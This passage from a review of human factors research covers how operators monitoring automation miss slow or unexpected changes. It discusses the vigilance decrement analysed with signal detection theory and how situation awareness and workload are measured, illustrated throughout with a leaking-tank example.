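It is doubtful, however, that two monitors miss changes independently. Jarvis, in *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit*, tracked the eyes of both pilots in 17 crews. With the autopilot off, the pilot flying looked at the attitude indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is banked or pitched, for an average of 213 seconds, and the pilot monitoring looked at it for 59. With the autopilot on, these times fell to 48 and 40 seconds, while both pilots looked more at the navigation display, for 53 and 51 seconds. The two pilots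 then divided their time almost identically, so they were likely to neglect the same instruments. Jarvis did not measure missed changes, but his results suggest that a second monitor adds less protection than multiplying the two monitors' miss rates implies.

### The chance of noticing

Whether an operator notices a change depends on how salient it is, how far it is from where they are looking, how much they expect it, and what else they have to do. Wickens extended SEEV, his model of where people look, to predict whether they will notice a change. The extended model, N-SEEV, moves a simulated eye around a cockpit about twice a second, using SEEV's four factors to choose where it goes next. An event then appears, and the model counts a miss if the eye does not reach it within 7.5 seconds. Repeating the simulation a thousand times gives a miss rate.

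*Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) tested the model by pooling 25 simulator studies of pilots who faced unexpected events, such as an aircraft on the runway or a warning light. On average, the pilots missed 32 per cent of these events. Expectancy made a large difference for events outside the window. Pilots missed 50 per cent of these when the event was the first surprise of the experiment, and 23 per cent when they had already experienced one. For events on the instrument panel, they missed 41 per cent in both cases, which the researchers had not predicted and could not fully explain.

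A compelling display also increased misses. Some pilots had a "highway in the sky", which draws the planned route as a tunnel to fly through. They missed 55 per cent of first surprises outside the window, compared with 33 per cent for pilots without it. More of the first surprises came from studies that used the tunnel display, so the tunnel may account for part of the apparent effect of expectancy.

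The model's predictions for six conditions correlated with the observed miss rates at 0.73, and all six were within 14 percentage points. This is modest support, because with only six points a correlation that strong would arise by chance about one time in ten. The researchers also chose the 7.5-second limit only because it fitted earlier data well. The model is more useful for finding poor designs than for forecasting exact rates. In one case, it predicted that a pilot who had to monitor a traffic display would miss 52 per cent of surprising events outside, and 83 per cent when also dealing with an engine failure.

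Conditions that make alerts hard to notice can worsen each other's effects. Steelman, McCarley and Wickens (2013), in *Great expectations*, had people steer a cursor by hand while watching for alerts at the edges of the display. Participants missed more alerts in places where alerts seldom appeared, and clutter and distance from the point of gaze impaired detection more in those places. Expecting an alert in a particular place partly compensated for it being faint or far away. A designer who tests a warning on people waiting for it will therefore overestimate how well it works.

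### From the laboratory to trained operators

The gorilla experiment tested whether ordinary viewers noticed something irrelevant to their task, whereas operators look for changes that matter to their work and have been trained where to look. Adams and Pew argued in *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* (1990) that people easily absorb events related to what they are doing, because the relevant knowledge is already active in memory. A pilot following the radio beam down to a runway readily notices a deviation from it. An unrelated event takes more effort to interpret, and the pilot may miss it.

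Training helps operators look in more useful places. *From Gaze Allocation to Scan Sequences* summarises earlier research in which experienced pilots scanned in a more organised way and paid more attention to relevant instruments than novices did. But Mumaw and colleagues checked six studies that linked expertise to shorter looks and found that the novices in four of them were student pilots, typically with 100 hours of flying or less. Such studies provide little evidence about differences among airline pilots, who need 1,500 hours before a US airline can hire them.

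Professionals clearly do miss changes as people do in the laboratory, as the 747 pilots and the 25 pooled studies show. The exact rates are less likely to apply outside experiments. Pilots in an experiment know that researchers may be planning something, so they may be more alert to surprises than on an ordinary flight. Accident reports can't be used to check the rates, because Wickens and colleagues found that nearly all the crews in them had eventually noticed the event, and the records rarely showed how long it took.

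Evidence from hospitals is weaker. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* covers two studies that simulated patient monitoring, both with nursing students. In one, the students had to detect a patient going into shock from changes in vital signs. The researchers counted students as having noticed if they looked at the relevant signs, but the reviewers rejected this as a poor measure.

### A drift with no event

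The leaking tank presents an extra difficulty because its valve never moves suddenly. If a pipe joint failed instead and ten litres a minute started to escape at once, the controller would soon open the valve from 50 to 60 per cent. An operator facing that way might notice the movement in peripheral vision, and one who missed it would find the reading ten points higher at the next look.

With the slow leak, the valve takes ten hours to move the same distance. *Attentive and Pre-Attentive Processes in Change Detection and Identification* explains that very slow changes do not activate the mechanism that makes abrupt ones stand out. The operator has to compare the valve with a remembered reading, which works poorly here. Suppose the operator checks every half-hour and can recognise a change of three points or more since the last look. The valve moves only half a point between looks, so the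 operator never notices a change and each time remembers a slightly higher reading. Checking every ten minutes would make the differences even smaller. An operator who compares the valve with a fixed reference, such as a mark at 50 per cent, could detect the drift after three hours.

Quick changes elsewhere on a display may not make a slow change harder to notice. *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli* describes an experiment with 11 videos, each combining a slow change with one to three quick ones. Viewers were no less likely to report the slow change when there were more quick changes. However, an experiment with only 11 videos could easily fail to reveal a small effect, and the viewers watched a single screen, whereas operators may have to turn away from one instrument to read another.

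Trained crews have faced similar drifts in simulators. Sarter describes an experiment by van Dijk and colleagues in which six Airbus A320 crews flew with a hidden fault that made the captain's and first officer's airspeed readings slowly diverge. Pilots who spent more time cross-checking the other pilot's display found the fault sooner. Comparing the two displays works even when each reading changes too slowly to notice, because pilots don't have to remember earlier readings. In a related experiment, van de Merwe and colleagues simulated a fuel leak for 12 A320 pilots but warned them to expect some malfunction. The pilots shifted their attention from the flight and navigation displays to the aircraft systems display, and crews that scanned widely and in a structured way diagnosed the leak faster and more accurately.

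## How detection declines over a long watch

The pilots who diagnosed the simulated fuel leak knew to expect a malfunction. Most people who monitor automation get no warning and may watch for hours before anything happens. Their ability to detect rare signals tends to decline the longer they watch, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Researchers have reproduced this decline many times, but they still disagree about what declines, why, and how much occurs outside the laboratory.

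### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines, which showed up as small blips on their screens. They missed more blips the longer they watched, although they were well trained and had every reason to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. *Vigilance* (See, 2014), a review for the US laboratory Sandia, describes the apparatus he built. A black pointer moved around a blank dial in steps of 0.3 inches, one step a second. Occasionally it jumped 0.6 inches, and participants pressed a key when they saw this.

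In Mackworth's clock test, the signal was a double jump, which occurred 12 times in 20 minutes according to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, or about 12 times per half-hour according to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock*. Only one movement in 100 to 150 was therefore a signal. Detections fell most between the first and second half-hours. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that accuracy dropped by about 10 per cent after 30 minutes, then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. Teichner reviewed many such experiments in 1974 and found that at least half of the eventual loss usually occurs within 15 minutes.

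*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) points out that individuals seldom follow these average curves closely. In a 1952 version of the clock test that deprived participants of sleep for several nights, one participant, Brian Shackel, did no worse as the nights went on.

Mackworth also tried ways to prevent the decline. Participants who rested for half an hour after their first half-hour of watching recovered completely. Others watched for two hours while waiting for a telephone call, which came after one hour and urged them to try harder. Their detections rose sharply after the call, although waiting for it had lowered their overall performance. Mackworth told a third group to expect more signals when an aircraft on a second display entered a danger zone, but this made no difference. The call may therefore have helped more by interrupting the watch than by stressing its importance,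 although it did both.

Feedback also improved detection. Later researchers found that even false feedback did, so See suggests that feedback works largely by motivating people.

### Sensitivity, criterion and lapses

An observer may miss more signals as a watch goes on because the signals become harder to distinguish from everything else, or because the observer comes to want more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates these causes by also counting false alarms, which are the observer's reports of signals that did not occur. Klein and Feltmate (2025) recount in *The vigilance decrement* that Donald Broadbent explained the theory to fellow vigilance researchers in 1961. It soon changed how these researchers analysed their experiments.

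The theory assumes that each event gives the observer some amount of evidence. Signals give more than non-signals on average, but both vary, so a weak signal can look less convincing than an unusual non-signal. The observer reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a chosen level, the criterion (c). Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the average evidence from signals and from non-signals, in standard deviations. Researchers estimate both from the hit rate H, the proportion of signals the observer reports, and the false-alarm rate F, the proportion of non-signals the observer reports:

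d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A positive c means the observer is cautious about reporting signals.

Suppose an operator's hit rate falls from 84 to 69 per cent during a watch, while the false-alarm rate falls from 2.3 to 0.6 per cent. At the start, z(H) is about 1.0 and z(F) about −2.0, which gives a d′ of 3.0 and a c of 0.5. Later, z(H) is 0.5 and z(F) is −2.5, so d′ is still 3.0 but c has risen to 1.0. The operator can distinguish signals from noise as well as before but has become more reluctant to report them.

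Hits could fall by the same amount for other reasons. If sensitivity alone had declined, false alarms would have risen to 6.7 per cent. The operator may also have stopped attending for part of the time, which researchers call lapsing. An operator who ignored 18 per cent of events and judged the rest as before would also catch 69 per cent of signals, with 1.9 per cent false alarms. The formulas would give a lower sensitivity and a higher criterion, even though neither had changed while the operator was attending.

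| What changed | Hits | False alarms | Calculated d′ | Calculated c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (start of watch) | 84% | 2.3% | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Criterion rose | 69% | 0.6% | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Sensitivity fell | 69% | 6.7% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Operator lapsed for 18% of events | 69% | 1.9% | 2.6 | 0.8 |

The remedy depends on why detection has declined. If sensitivity has fallen, designers need to make the signal easier to detect. In a 1970 experiment by Warm and colleagues, observers caught fewer than a quarter of signals that lasted half a second, but nearly all of those that lasted four seconds or more. When Corcoran and colleagues made the sounds in a listening task louder halfway through, detections rose for the rest of the session. Designers can also show a reference value beside a reading, so that the operator does not have to remember what is normal.

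If the criterion has risen, managers can ask operators to report doubtful cases, which will produce more hits but also more false alarms. They can also make signals less rare by inserting artificial ones. Mackie and colleagues did this in simulated four-hour sonar watches on four consecutive nights. With four signals an hour, operators who received artificial signals showed no decrement, while a control group did. When Donald tried the method with 73 people watching 90 minutes of video from an industrial plant, it had no statistically significant effect, possibly because human behaviour is harder to fake convincingly than a sonar contact.

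Neither remedy helps an operator much once they have stopped attending, unless the signal lasts until their attention returns. Breaks and changes of task address lapses more directly. In 1958 Jenkins interrupted a watch for 30 seconds every five minutes, which greatly reduced the fall in detections and the slowing of responses. In *Vigilance Decrement Measurement, Prediction, and Intervention Design in Safety-Critical Environments*, Prendez (2026) reviewed 52 studies of 18 kinds of intervention and judged breaks and changes of task to be among the most sustainable in practice.

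### The dispute over what declines

Two of the first studies to apply signal detection theory to vigilance, both published in 1963, had different results. Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that the criterion rose, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell. Mackworth then showed that the result could depend on the event rate, which is how often observers are shown something to judge, whether or not it is a signal. When observers watched for brighter flashes among ordinary ones, their sensitivity fell if the flashes came quickly but not if they came slowly.

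In 1979 Parasuraman added a second condition, that the task must rely on memory. Some of his listeners had to detect when a burst of noise contained a tone, so each burst gave them everything they needed to judge it. Others had to detect a slightly louder tone in a series, which meant comparing each tone with a remembered standard. The sounds came either 15 or 30 times a minute. Hits and false alarms fell in all four groups, which is consistent with every group becoming more cautious. But sensitivity fell only in the group that relied on memory at the faster rate.

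In a larger analysis in 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity declined in the vast majority of them. The decline still depended on event rate and type of task, but it was much more widespread than Parasuraman's results had suggested.

Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that many such declines in sensitivity (d′) were artefacts of the calculation, because observers in modern vigilance tasks make so few false alarms. For example, if an observer's d′ stays at 3.0 while the response criterion, c, rises from 1.0 to 1.5, hits should fall from 69 to 50 per cent and false alarms from 0.6 to 0.1 per cent. With only 100 non-signals in each period, the observer may well make no false alarms in either. The formula for d′ does not work with a rate of zero, so a researcher might enter half a false alarm (0.5 per cent) for both periods.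 The calculated d′ then falls from 3.1 to 2.6, although the observer's sensitivity has not changed.

To test the argument, Thomson and colleagues asked people to respond to words that named four-legged animals. One group also saw lures, names of animals without four legs, which were similar enough to the targets to cause more false alarms. When the researchers compared responses to only the targets and lures, the criterion had risen but sensitivity had not fallen.

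Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017) replied in *A critical examination of the research and theoretical underpinnings*, stressing the earlier evidence on event rate and task type and citing Helton and Russell's experiments on the role of working memory. Klein and Feltmate agree that Thomson's team ignored much of this literature. The lure experiment shows that a rising criterion can look like a loss of sensitivity. However, it did not test the conditions in which Parasuraman had found a loss, because recognising an animal's name does not involve comparing faint stimuli with a remembered standard.

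Hit and false-alarm rates alone cannot identify lapses. To identify them, McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, varied the strength of the signal and plotted how often people reported it at each strength. The curve rises from near zero for the weakest signals to near 100 per cent for the strongest. A loss of sensitivity makes the curve less steep, and a higher criterion shifts it towards stronger signals. Lapses lower the top of the curve, because a person who is not attending misses even obvious signals. McCarley and Yamani compared the first and last blocks of a visual task in 99 young adults and found evidence of all three changes.

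Later studies have mostly confirmed the changes in criterion and lapses, but not the loss of sensitivity. Gyles and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment online in *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*. They found decisive evidence of more lapses, strong evidence of a higher criterion and only slight evidence of lower sensitivity. Román-Caballero and colleagues (2022) applied the method to existing data from 553 people doing a different task in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, and changes in criterion and lapses again accounted for the decline. Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023) reached the same conclusion in a preregistered replication, *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*. The preprint *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* adds a change in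 the rate of guessing. These studies are not fully independent, because McCarley, Yamani or both worked on several of them.

*Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) called for tasks that produce enough false alarms to measure sensitivity properly. In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (Skinner, Cook and colleagues, 2026), people watched a continuous stream of images and judged whether each was short (1.64 seconds) or long (2.04 seconds). One image in ten was long. The criterion rose, while sensitivity showed no measurable change. Because every image required an answer, a missing answer indicated a lapse. Missing answers became more common, but they did not explain the rise in criterion or the lack of measurable change in sensitivity.

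This task had both features that Parasuraman associated with a loss of sensitivity. About 36 images appeared each minute, and people had to compare each one with a remembered duration. The result counts against his rule, although he had not claimed that these conditions always produce a loss. On present evidence, people become more cautious during a watch and probably lapse more often. Some may also become less able to distinguish signals, most plausibly when events are fast and hard to judge. However, nobody has repeated the older comparisons across many types of task with methods that avoid the artefact.

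### Why watching fails

Signal detection theory describes these changes without explaining them. One explanation is that watching uses up mental resources faster than the brain can restore them. In 2014, See considered this the best-supported theory. It fits the finding that detection suffers when events come faster, when observers must hold a standard in memory, and when events come at irregular times, so that observers cannot rest between them. It also fits the complete recovery after Mackworth's half-hour break. However, nobody has firmly identified the resource. Changes in the brain's blood flow and metabolism accompany the decrement, but they could result from disengaging from the task rather than cause it.

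Another possible cause is monotony. Bored observers start to think about other things, and they report more off-task thoughts as a watch goes on. Making a task more varied or engaging sometimes improves detection, which is hard to explain if the original task had already exhausted the observer. But detection also declines in jumping spiders, and mind-wandering is unlikely to be the reason. In an experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, the spiders' detection rate fell from 57 to 40 per cent over three periods of about four minutes. The decline in spiders may have a different cause from the decline in people.

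These explanations seem to make opposite assumptions about whether watching is too much work or too little. Warm, Dember and Hancock concluded from several experiments that underload is a myth. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, quotes their description of vigilance tasks as "exacting, capacity-draining assignments" that cause considerable mental demand and frustration. A quiet watch is therefore demanding even if the operator hardly moves. This finding does not prove that a resource runs out, though, because keeping attention on a monotonous task also takes effort and can be tiring.

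Thomson and colleagues combined the two views in 2015. They proposed that the amount of mental resources stays constant, but that the mind drifts by default to personal concerns and people gradually lose the control that keeps it on the task, so more resources go to unrelated thoughts. This explains lapses without assuming that resources run out. It does not explain why control weakens, and researchers have not tested the proposal extensively. One possibility is that people unconsciously weigh the benefit of continuing against that of doing something else, and that continuing seems less worthwhile as a watch goes on without reward.

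A fourth explanation treats the rising criterion as a sensible adjustment to rare signals. The best criterion depends on how rare signals are and how much each outcome matters. Gawron gives a formula for it, which in words is

β = (non-signals ÷ signals) × (stakes on a non-signal ÷ stakes on a signal)

The stakes on a signal are the value of catching it plus the penalty for missing it. The stakes on a non-signal are the value of correctly ignoring it plus the penalty for a false alarm. The resulting β converts to the earlier scale by c = ln(β) ÷ d′.

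Suppose an observer has a d′ of 3.0 and the stakes on a signal are five times those on a non-signal. If the observer expects 22 non-signals for every signal, the best β is 4.4 and the best c is about 0.5. If the observer then learns that the true figure is 100, the best β rises to 20 and the best c to 1.0. Learning how rare signals are would therefore be enough to produce the shift in the worked example, where hits fell from 84 to 69 per cent.

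In 1978 Craig analysed 30 published studies and found that observers at first report more signals than occur, then reduce their reports towards the true number. In the worked example, with 100 non-signals per signal, the operator initially makes about 314 reports for every 100 signals, most of them false alarms, and later about 129. The adjustment can also go too far, because an observer who has become cautious misses weak signals, concludes that signals are even rarer, and becomes more cautious still.

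If detection declines because observers adjust to rare signals, training with unrealistically frequent signals should make the later decline worse, and Gawron cites evidence that it does. But in experiments that See cites, people who had trained with frequent signals later detected more, whatever the later signal rate. Adjustment to rare signals also fails to explain why a break restores detection, since an observer is unlikely to forget within half an hour how rare the signals were. It accounts best for the higher criterion, while boredom and weakening control account better for lapses. Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single theory will explain the whole decrement.

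### Watches outside the laboratory

Peter Hancock has argued that the decline in detection is largely a product of the experiments, which force people to keep up an artificial watch. Real watches differ in ways that could matter. In many laboratory tasks, a person sits alone and watches one display that presents about 30 signals an hour. A sentry may stand six-hour watches for weeks without a significant signal, while a control room operator has many displays, talks to colleagues and gets up to do other jobs.

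Varied work may reduce the decline in detection. In several experiments by Adams and colleagues, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. Conversation and other duties may also help, as the short interruptions did in Jenkins's experiment, but they can take the operator's eyes off the display just when something changes.

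The best test in a working control room gave a mixed result. In 1995 Pigeau and colleagues inserted simulated aircraft tracks, identical in appearance to real ones, into the live air picture at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command. Operators showed no overall decline with time on watch, but those on the midnight shift did. See regards this as consistent with laboratory research. It is also evidence that awake, experienced operators can sometimes avoid the decline. The inserted tracks may have helped them, since adding signals is a remedy for the decline. Real signals are often too rare for researchers to measure a decline without adding more, so this problem is hard to avoid.

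Other field studies measured concentration or attention rather than missed signals. Donald and Donald had 42 working surveillance operators watch 90 minutes of video from diamond processing plants. About 23 per cent lost concentration in the first half-hour, 60 per cent in the second and 50 per cent in the third. Van Leeuwen and colleagues studied 30 ships' officers on four-hour watches in a realistic bridge simulator. The officers were slower and lapsed more often on a separate attention test at the end of each watch, but this does not show that they overlooked other ships.

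*Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously* (Sharpe, Horne and Blacker, 2026) makes a stronger case that the decrement occurs in real jobs, citing a review that found declines within 5 to 15 minutes in military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding tasks. In that review, a statistic called partial eta squared often exceeded 0.70, which Sharpe and colleagues take to mean that time on task explains most of the variation in performance. This overstates the result, because the statistic leaves out variation explained by other factors, which can include lasting differences between people. Sharpe and colleagues acknowledge that experience, feedback and task structure affect the size of the decline, and that there is no agreed maximum time for continuous monitoring. Any such limit would also have to allow for complacency towards reliable automation, which can reduce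 monitoring whether or not the operator is tired.

In a plant, how long a signal lasts may matter more than how long the operator has been on watch. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections do not decline when the signal stays visible until someone responds. Mackworth's double jump lasted only an instant, so a brief lapse of attention was enough to miss it. The valve on the leaking tank stays open at 60 per cent, so an operator whose attention wanders for a minute can still notice it afterwards. Lapses will usually delay detection of a fault like this rather than prevent it, if the operator looks at the valve again and recognises that 60 per cent is wrong.

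## How situation awareness and attentional demand are measured

An observer who sees an operator look at the leaking tank's valve cannot tell whether the operator has recognised that 60 per cent is wrong. Researchers therefore usually test operators with questions that have correct answers or have them rate their own awareness. Others rely on expert observers or on physiological signals such as eye movements. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), which combines 14 earlier reviews covering more than 477 studies, counted 38 tools and found limited evidence for the validity or reliability of most of them.

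Many studies depend on these tools. Fang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Situation Awareness*, found 2,860 studies. Driving (600) and medicine (572) each had more studies than aviation (428), where the concept began.

### Freezing the simulation

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) requires a simulator. The experimenter stops the simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict and blanks the displays. The operator answers questions about the situation at that moment, and then the simulation resumes. The experimenter bases the questions on an analysis of what the operator must know to meet their goals, and scores the answers against what was happening in the simulation.

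For the leaking tank at the tenth hour, there could be one question for each level of situation awareness:

| Level | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | How far open is the inlet valve? | 60 per cent, within 3 points |
| 2. Understanding | What best explains the valve's position: normal operation, a higher draw, a lower supply pressure or a leak? | A leak |
| 3. Projection | If nobody intervenes, how long will it be before the water level starts to fall? | 40 hours, within 5 hours |

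The score for each question is the percentage of correct answers. Suppose 20 operators use the plant's old display and another 20 use a new one that marks the valve's normal position. If 8 operators in the first group and 16 in the second answer the level 1 question correctly, the new display probably helps people see the drift. If only 7 and 8 answer the level 2 question correctly, it has done little to help them understand it, since 5 in each group would be right by guessing. A single average across the questions would hide this difference.

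*Measuring Situation Awareness* recommends at least two or three freezes in each scenario, at random times and three to six minutes apart, with 10 to 15 questions each time. The questions should cover many parts of the situation, partly because operators will probably check whatever they have been asked about, such as a valve, before the next freeze. In 1995 Sarter and Woods objected that the interruptions and questions may change the awareness that the experimenter wants to measure. Eleven studies checked whether freezes harmed performance or raised workload, and none found that they did, but these results do not show whether freezes change awareness.

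SAGAT also requires operators to remember what the displays showed, whereas in a control room they could look again. Endsley found no link between SAGAT scores and working memory, so the technique is probably not just a memory test. It may still underrate operators who rely on the display for details and remember only what those details mean. Such an operator might miss the level 1 question about the valve and still answer the other two correctly. Stanton, Salmon and Walker argue in *State-of-the-science review of Situation Awareness Models* that better mental representations tend to be more economical, and Bainbridge observed that operators who run a plant by hand remember few raw readings.

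### Asking while the task continues

With the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the task continues and the displays stay visible during questioning. A signal indicates that a question is waiting, and the operator accepts it when ready. The time taken to accept the question indicates workload, and the time then taken to answer it correctly indicates situation awareness, on the assumption that a person who is following the situation either knows the answer or knows where to find it.

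The experimenter might ask whether more water is entering the tank than is reaching the process. An operator who has been following the leak may say yes within two seconds, while one who has not may need nine seconds to find and compare the two flow meters. SAGAT would record the second operator as wrong or guessing, whereas SPAM would record a correct but slow answer.

Slow answers can have other causes, such as a heavy workload, and Endsley found that SPAM scores correlate with workload. Operators can also postpone a question until they are less busy, so the experimenter may learn little about their awareness at the busiest moments, when it is most at risk. SPAM can also be intrusive, and it harmed performance or raised workload in 6 of the 15 studies that measured these effects. Its main advantage is that researchers can use it where nobody can stop the process. However, a question about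 the two flows could alert an operator who had missed the leak.

### Operators' ratings of their own awareness

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which Taylor published in 1990, is a questionnaire that operators complete after the task. The full version has ten items, each rated from 1 to 7, in three groups. Demand covers how unstable, complex and variable the situation was. Supply covers the operator's alertness, concentration, division of attention and spare capacity. Understanding covers the amount and quality of the information and the operator's familiarity with the situation. A short version has one rating for each group. The score is

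SART = understanding + supply − demand

The short version can give a higher score to an operator who knows less. Suppose two operators complete it at the tank's tenth hour. One has not noticed the leak and rates understanding 6, supply 3 and demand 1, for a score of 8. The other has found the leak, is working out what to do, and rates understanding 5, supply 5 and demand 4, for a score of 6.

This can happen because people cannot account for what they do not know they missed. Controllers with the kind of faulty picture Hitchcock warned about would probably rate themselves highly too. The outcome of the task can also affect the ratings, because people who did well tend to assume they understood what was happening.

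Most studies that compared SART with SAGAT or SPAM found no significant correlation. In one study, participants answered factual questions and rated their confidence in each answer. Higher SART scores were associated with higher confidence but lower accuracy. Endsley concluded that self-ratings reflect confidence and workload more than awareness. Confidence is still worth measuring, because an operator who feels sure of the situation has little reason to check it. Comparing confidence with accuracy can identify operators who don't realize they are wrong.

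### Workload ratings

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland published in 1988, is a questionnaire about workload. Operators rate six aspects of a task from 0 to 100. They then compare the aspects in pairs, choosing the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. Six aspects make 15 pairs, and the number of times an operator chooses an aspect is its weight. An operator might rate a quiet shift like this:

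| Aspect | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 60 | 5 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 20 | 1 |
| Performance (0 is perfect, 100 is failure) | 30 | 2 |
| Effort | 55 | 4 |
| Frustration | 45 | 3 |

Multiplying each rating by its weight, adding the results and dividing by 15 gives a workload of 49. Many researchers leave out the weights and take a plain average, which here would be 37. Scores from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable.

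Operators usually rate their workload afterwards, so their rating of a mostly quiet four-hour watch may not reflect a hectic ten minutes within it. The ratings also reflect how much of their capacity operators felt they were using, which may differ from the attention the task required. For example, an operator who never notices a leak doesn't try to diagnose it and may report a light workload.

Researchers can estimate attentional demand from the task itself, as Senders did when he calculated how much viewing time a set of dials needs. They can also give operators a secondary task, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on. Slower responses to the light suggest that the main task leaves less attention to spare. This method doesn't rely on operators' impressions, but the secondary task adds to the load it is supposed to measure.

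### Why SART overlaps with workload

SART's demand items resemble the NASA-TLX ratings of mental demand and time pressure, and its supply items resemble the effort rating. A correlation between the two questionnaires may therefore arise partly because people answer similar questions twice.

To see how large this effect could be, suppose that understanding, supply and demand vary independently between operators and by equal amounts. Suppose also that operators' workload ratings have a correlation of 0.8 with demand and none with understanding or supply. Their correlation with the SART score is then

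−0.8 ÷ √3 ≈ −0.46

The square root of three appears because the SART score combines three equally variable parts. A researcher who found this correlation might conclude that higher workload reduces situation awareness, although in this example workload is unrelated to how well operators understand the situation. If workload ratings followed supply instead of demand, the correlation would be +0.46. Some studies have found that SART scores rise with NASA-TLX scores, which could happen if the people who tried hardest gave high ratings for both supply and effort. Researchers can avoid much of the problem by reporting SART's three parts separately and comparing workload only with understanding.

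Workload and awareness can also be related for real reasons. An operator who checks more displays works harder and learns more, while an overloaded operator has less attention left for checking. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, studied people operating unmanned vehicles on an inspection task and found that situation awareness fell by about 20 per cent as workload increased. They measured workload with ratings and a secondary task, but half the participants showed a correlation with awareness on only one of these measures, and another 30 per cent showed none on either. The average result would therefore be a poor guide to an individual operator, and a workload score cannot replace a test of awareness.

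### Which measures detect differences?

In 2021 Endsley published a meta-analysis of 243 studies that used objective questions to measure situation awareness. She counted how often each technique detected a difference researchers expected, for example between two displays or between novices and experts. SAGAT did so in 94 per cent of studies, other questions asked in real time in 73 per cent, and SPAM in 64 per cent.

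The 94 per cent comes from 64 studies that used SAGAT as Endsley intended. The figure was 85.5 per cent across all 152 SAGAT studies, including those that questioned people only at the end of a trial or combined all the answers into one score. Both figures were calculated as if every expected difference were real, so if a new display did not improve awareness, a technique that correctly found no improvement was counted as a failure.

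A more serious problem is that many studies make several comparisons, so at least one may be significant by chance. Suppose a researcher compares two equally good displays on ten separate SAGAT questions, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive. If the questions are independent, the chance of at least one significant difference is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) criticised Endsley's analysis for this reason in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*. They focused on another part of the analysis, which examined whether situation awareness scores predict performance. Endsley gave a paper full marks if at least one of its correlations was positive and significant, and averaged only the correlations that were significant or nearly so.

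The median study in the papers they re-examined had 24 participants. At that size, a correlation must be at least about 0.27 to approach significance, so Endsley's method excluded smaller ones. The method also made high marks easy to get. If the true correlation were 0.29, a single test with 24 people would have a 41 per cent chance of being significant. With three correlations, the median number reported per paper, the chance of at least one being significant would be 79 per cent.

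When Bakdash and colleagues included all 241 correlations from 38 of Endsley's papers, significant or not, the average correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.29. Even 0.29 may be too high, because they found another 139 results that the papers had omitted or had described only as non-significant.

They did not recalculate the 94, 73 and 64 per cent figures for detecting differences, but suspected a similar flaw in them. The percentages are therefore probably too high, although this does not show that SPAM is as sensitive as SAGAT. *Measuring Situation Awareness* still recommends SAGAT as the best-supported technique, but acknowledges that all the evidence it found in SAGAT's favour came from two reviews by Endsley, who invented it. Those reviews do cover more than 200 studies by many researchers.

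### How closely awareness and performance are related

In a larger meta-analysis, Bakdash and five co-authors (2021) analysed 678 correlations between situation awareness and performance from 77 papers. The average correlation was 0.26, so differences in awareness scores account for about 7 per cent of the variation in performance (0.26²). If both scores are normally distributed, the person with the higher awareness score will also perform better in about 58 out of 100 randomly chosen pairs of people, compared with 50 if the scores were unrelated.

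Studies vary widely around this average. An individual correlation could plausibly fall anywhere from −0.15 to 0.60, so awareness scores may predict performance fairly well in some settings and not at all in others. The researchers could not explain most of this variation. They concluded that interventions that improve situation awareness may not meaningfully improve performance, and that the major theories may need revision.

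Yuan, Zhao and Jia (2026) seem more positive in *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness*, a meta-analysis of 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024. They describe the association between awareness and performance as moderate. The disagreement may be mostly about wording, since researchers conventionally call a correlation of 0.3 medium, and 0.26 is close to that. Only some of their 265 effect sizes concern performance, because the analysis also covers seven factors that may influence awareness. Of these factors, the type of task had the strongest association with awareness, which is another reason to be careful about applying an average from many kinds of work to one control room.

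### What the scores are supposed to measure

Some of this variation may arise because researchers disagree about what situation awareness is. Endsley defines it as what a person knows at a given moment, which SAGAT tests. Smith and Hancock proposed in 1995 that it arises from a continuing cycle between a person and the environment, in which what people know directs where they look, and what they find changes what they know. For example, an operator who suspects a leak checks the flow meters, and the readings confirm the suspicion or rule it out. A SAGAT freeze just before that check would record that the operator did not know about the leak, but not that he or she was about to find it.

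Stanton and colleagues extend situation awareness to whole systems of people and equipment. In their account of Air France flight 447, the cockpit systems were not aware of the aircraft's airspeed, and the crew were then unaware of why the autopilot had disconnected. For the tank, this approach would examine how information moves around the plant. The day shift may know the valve's usual position, the night operator may know its current one, and a maintenance log may contain a note about low supply pressure. Testing only the night operator would not show that a better handover could have exposed the leak.

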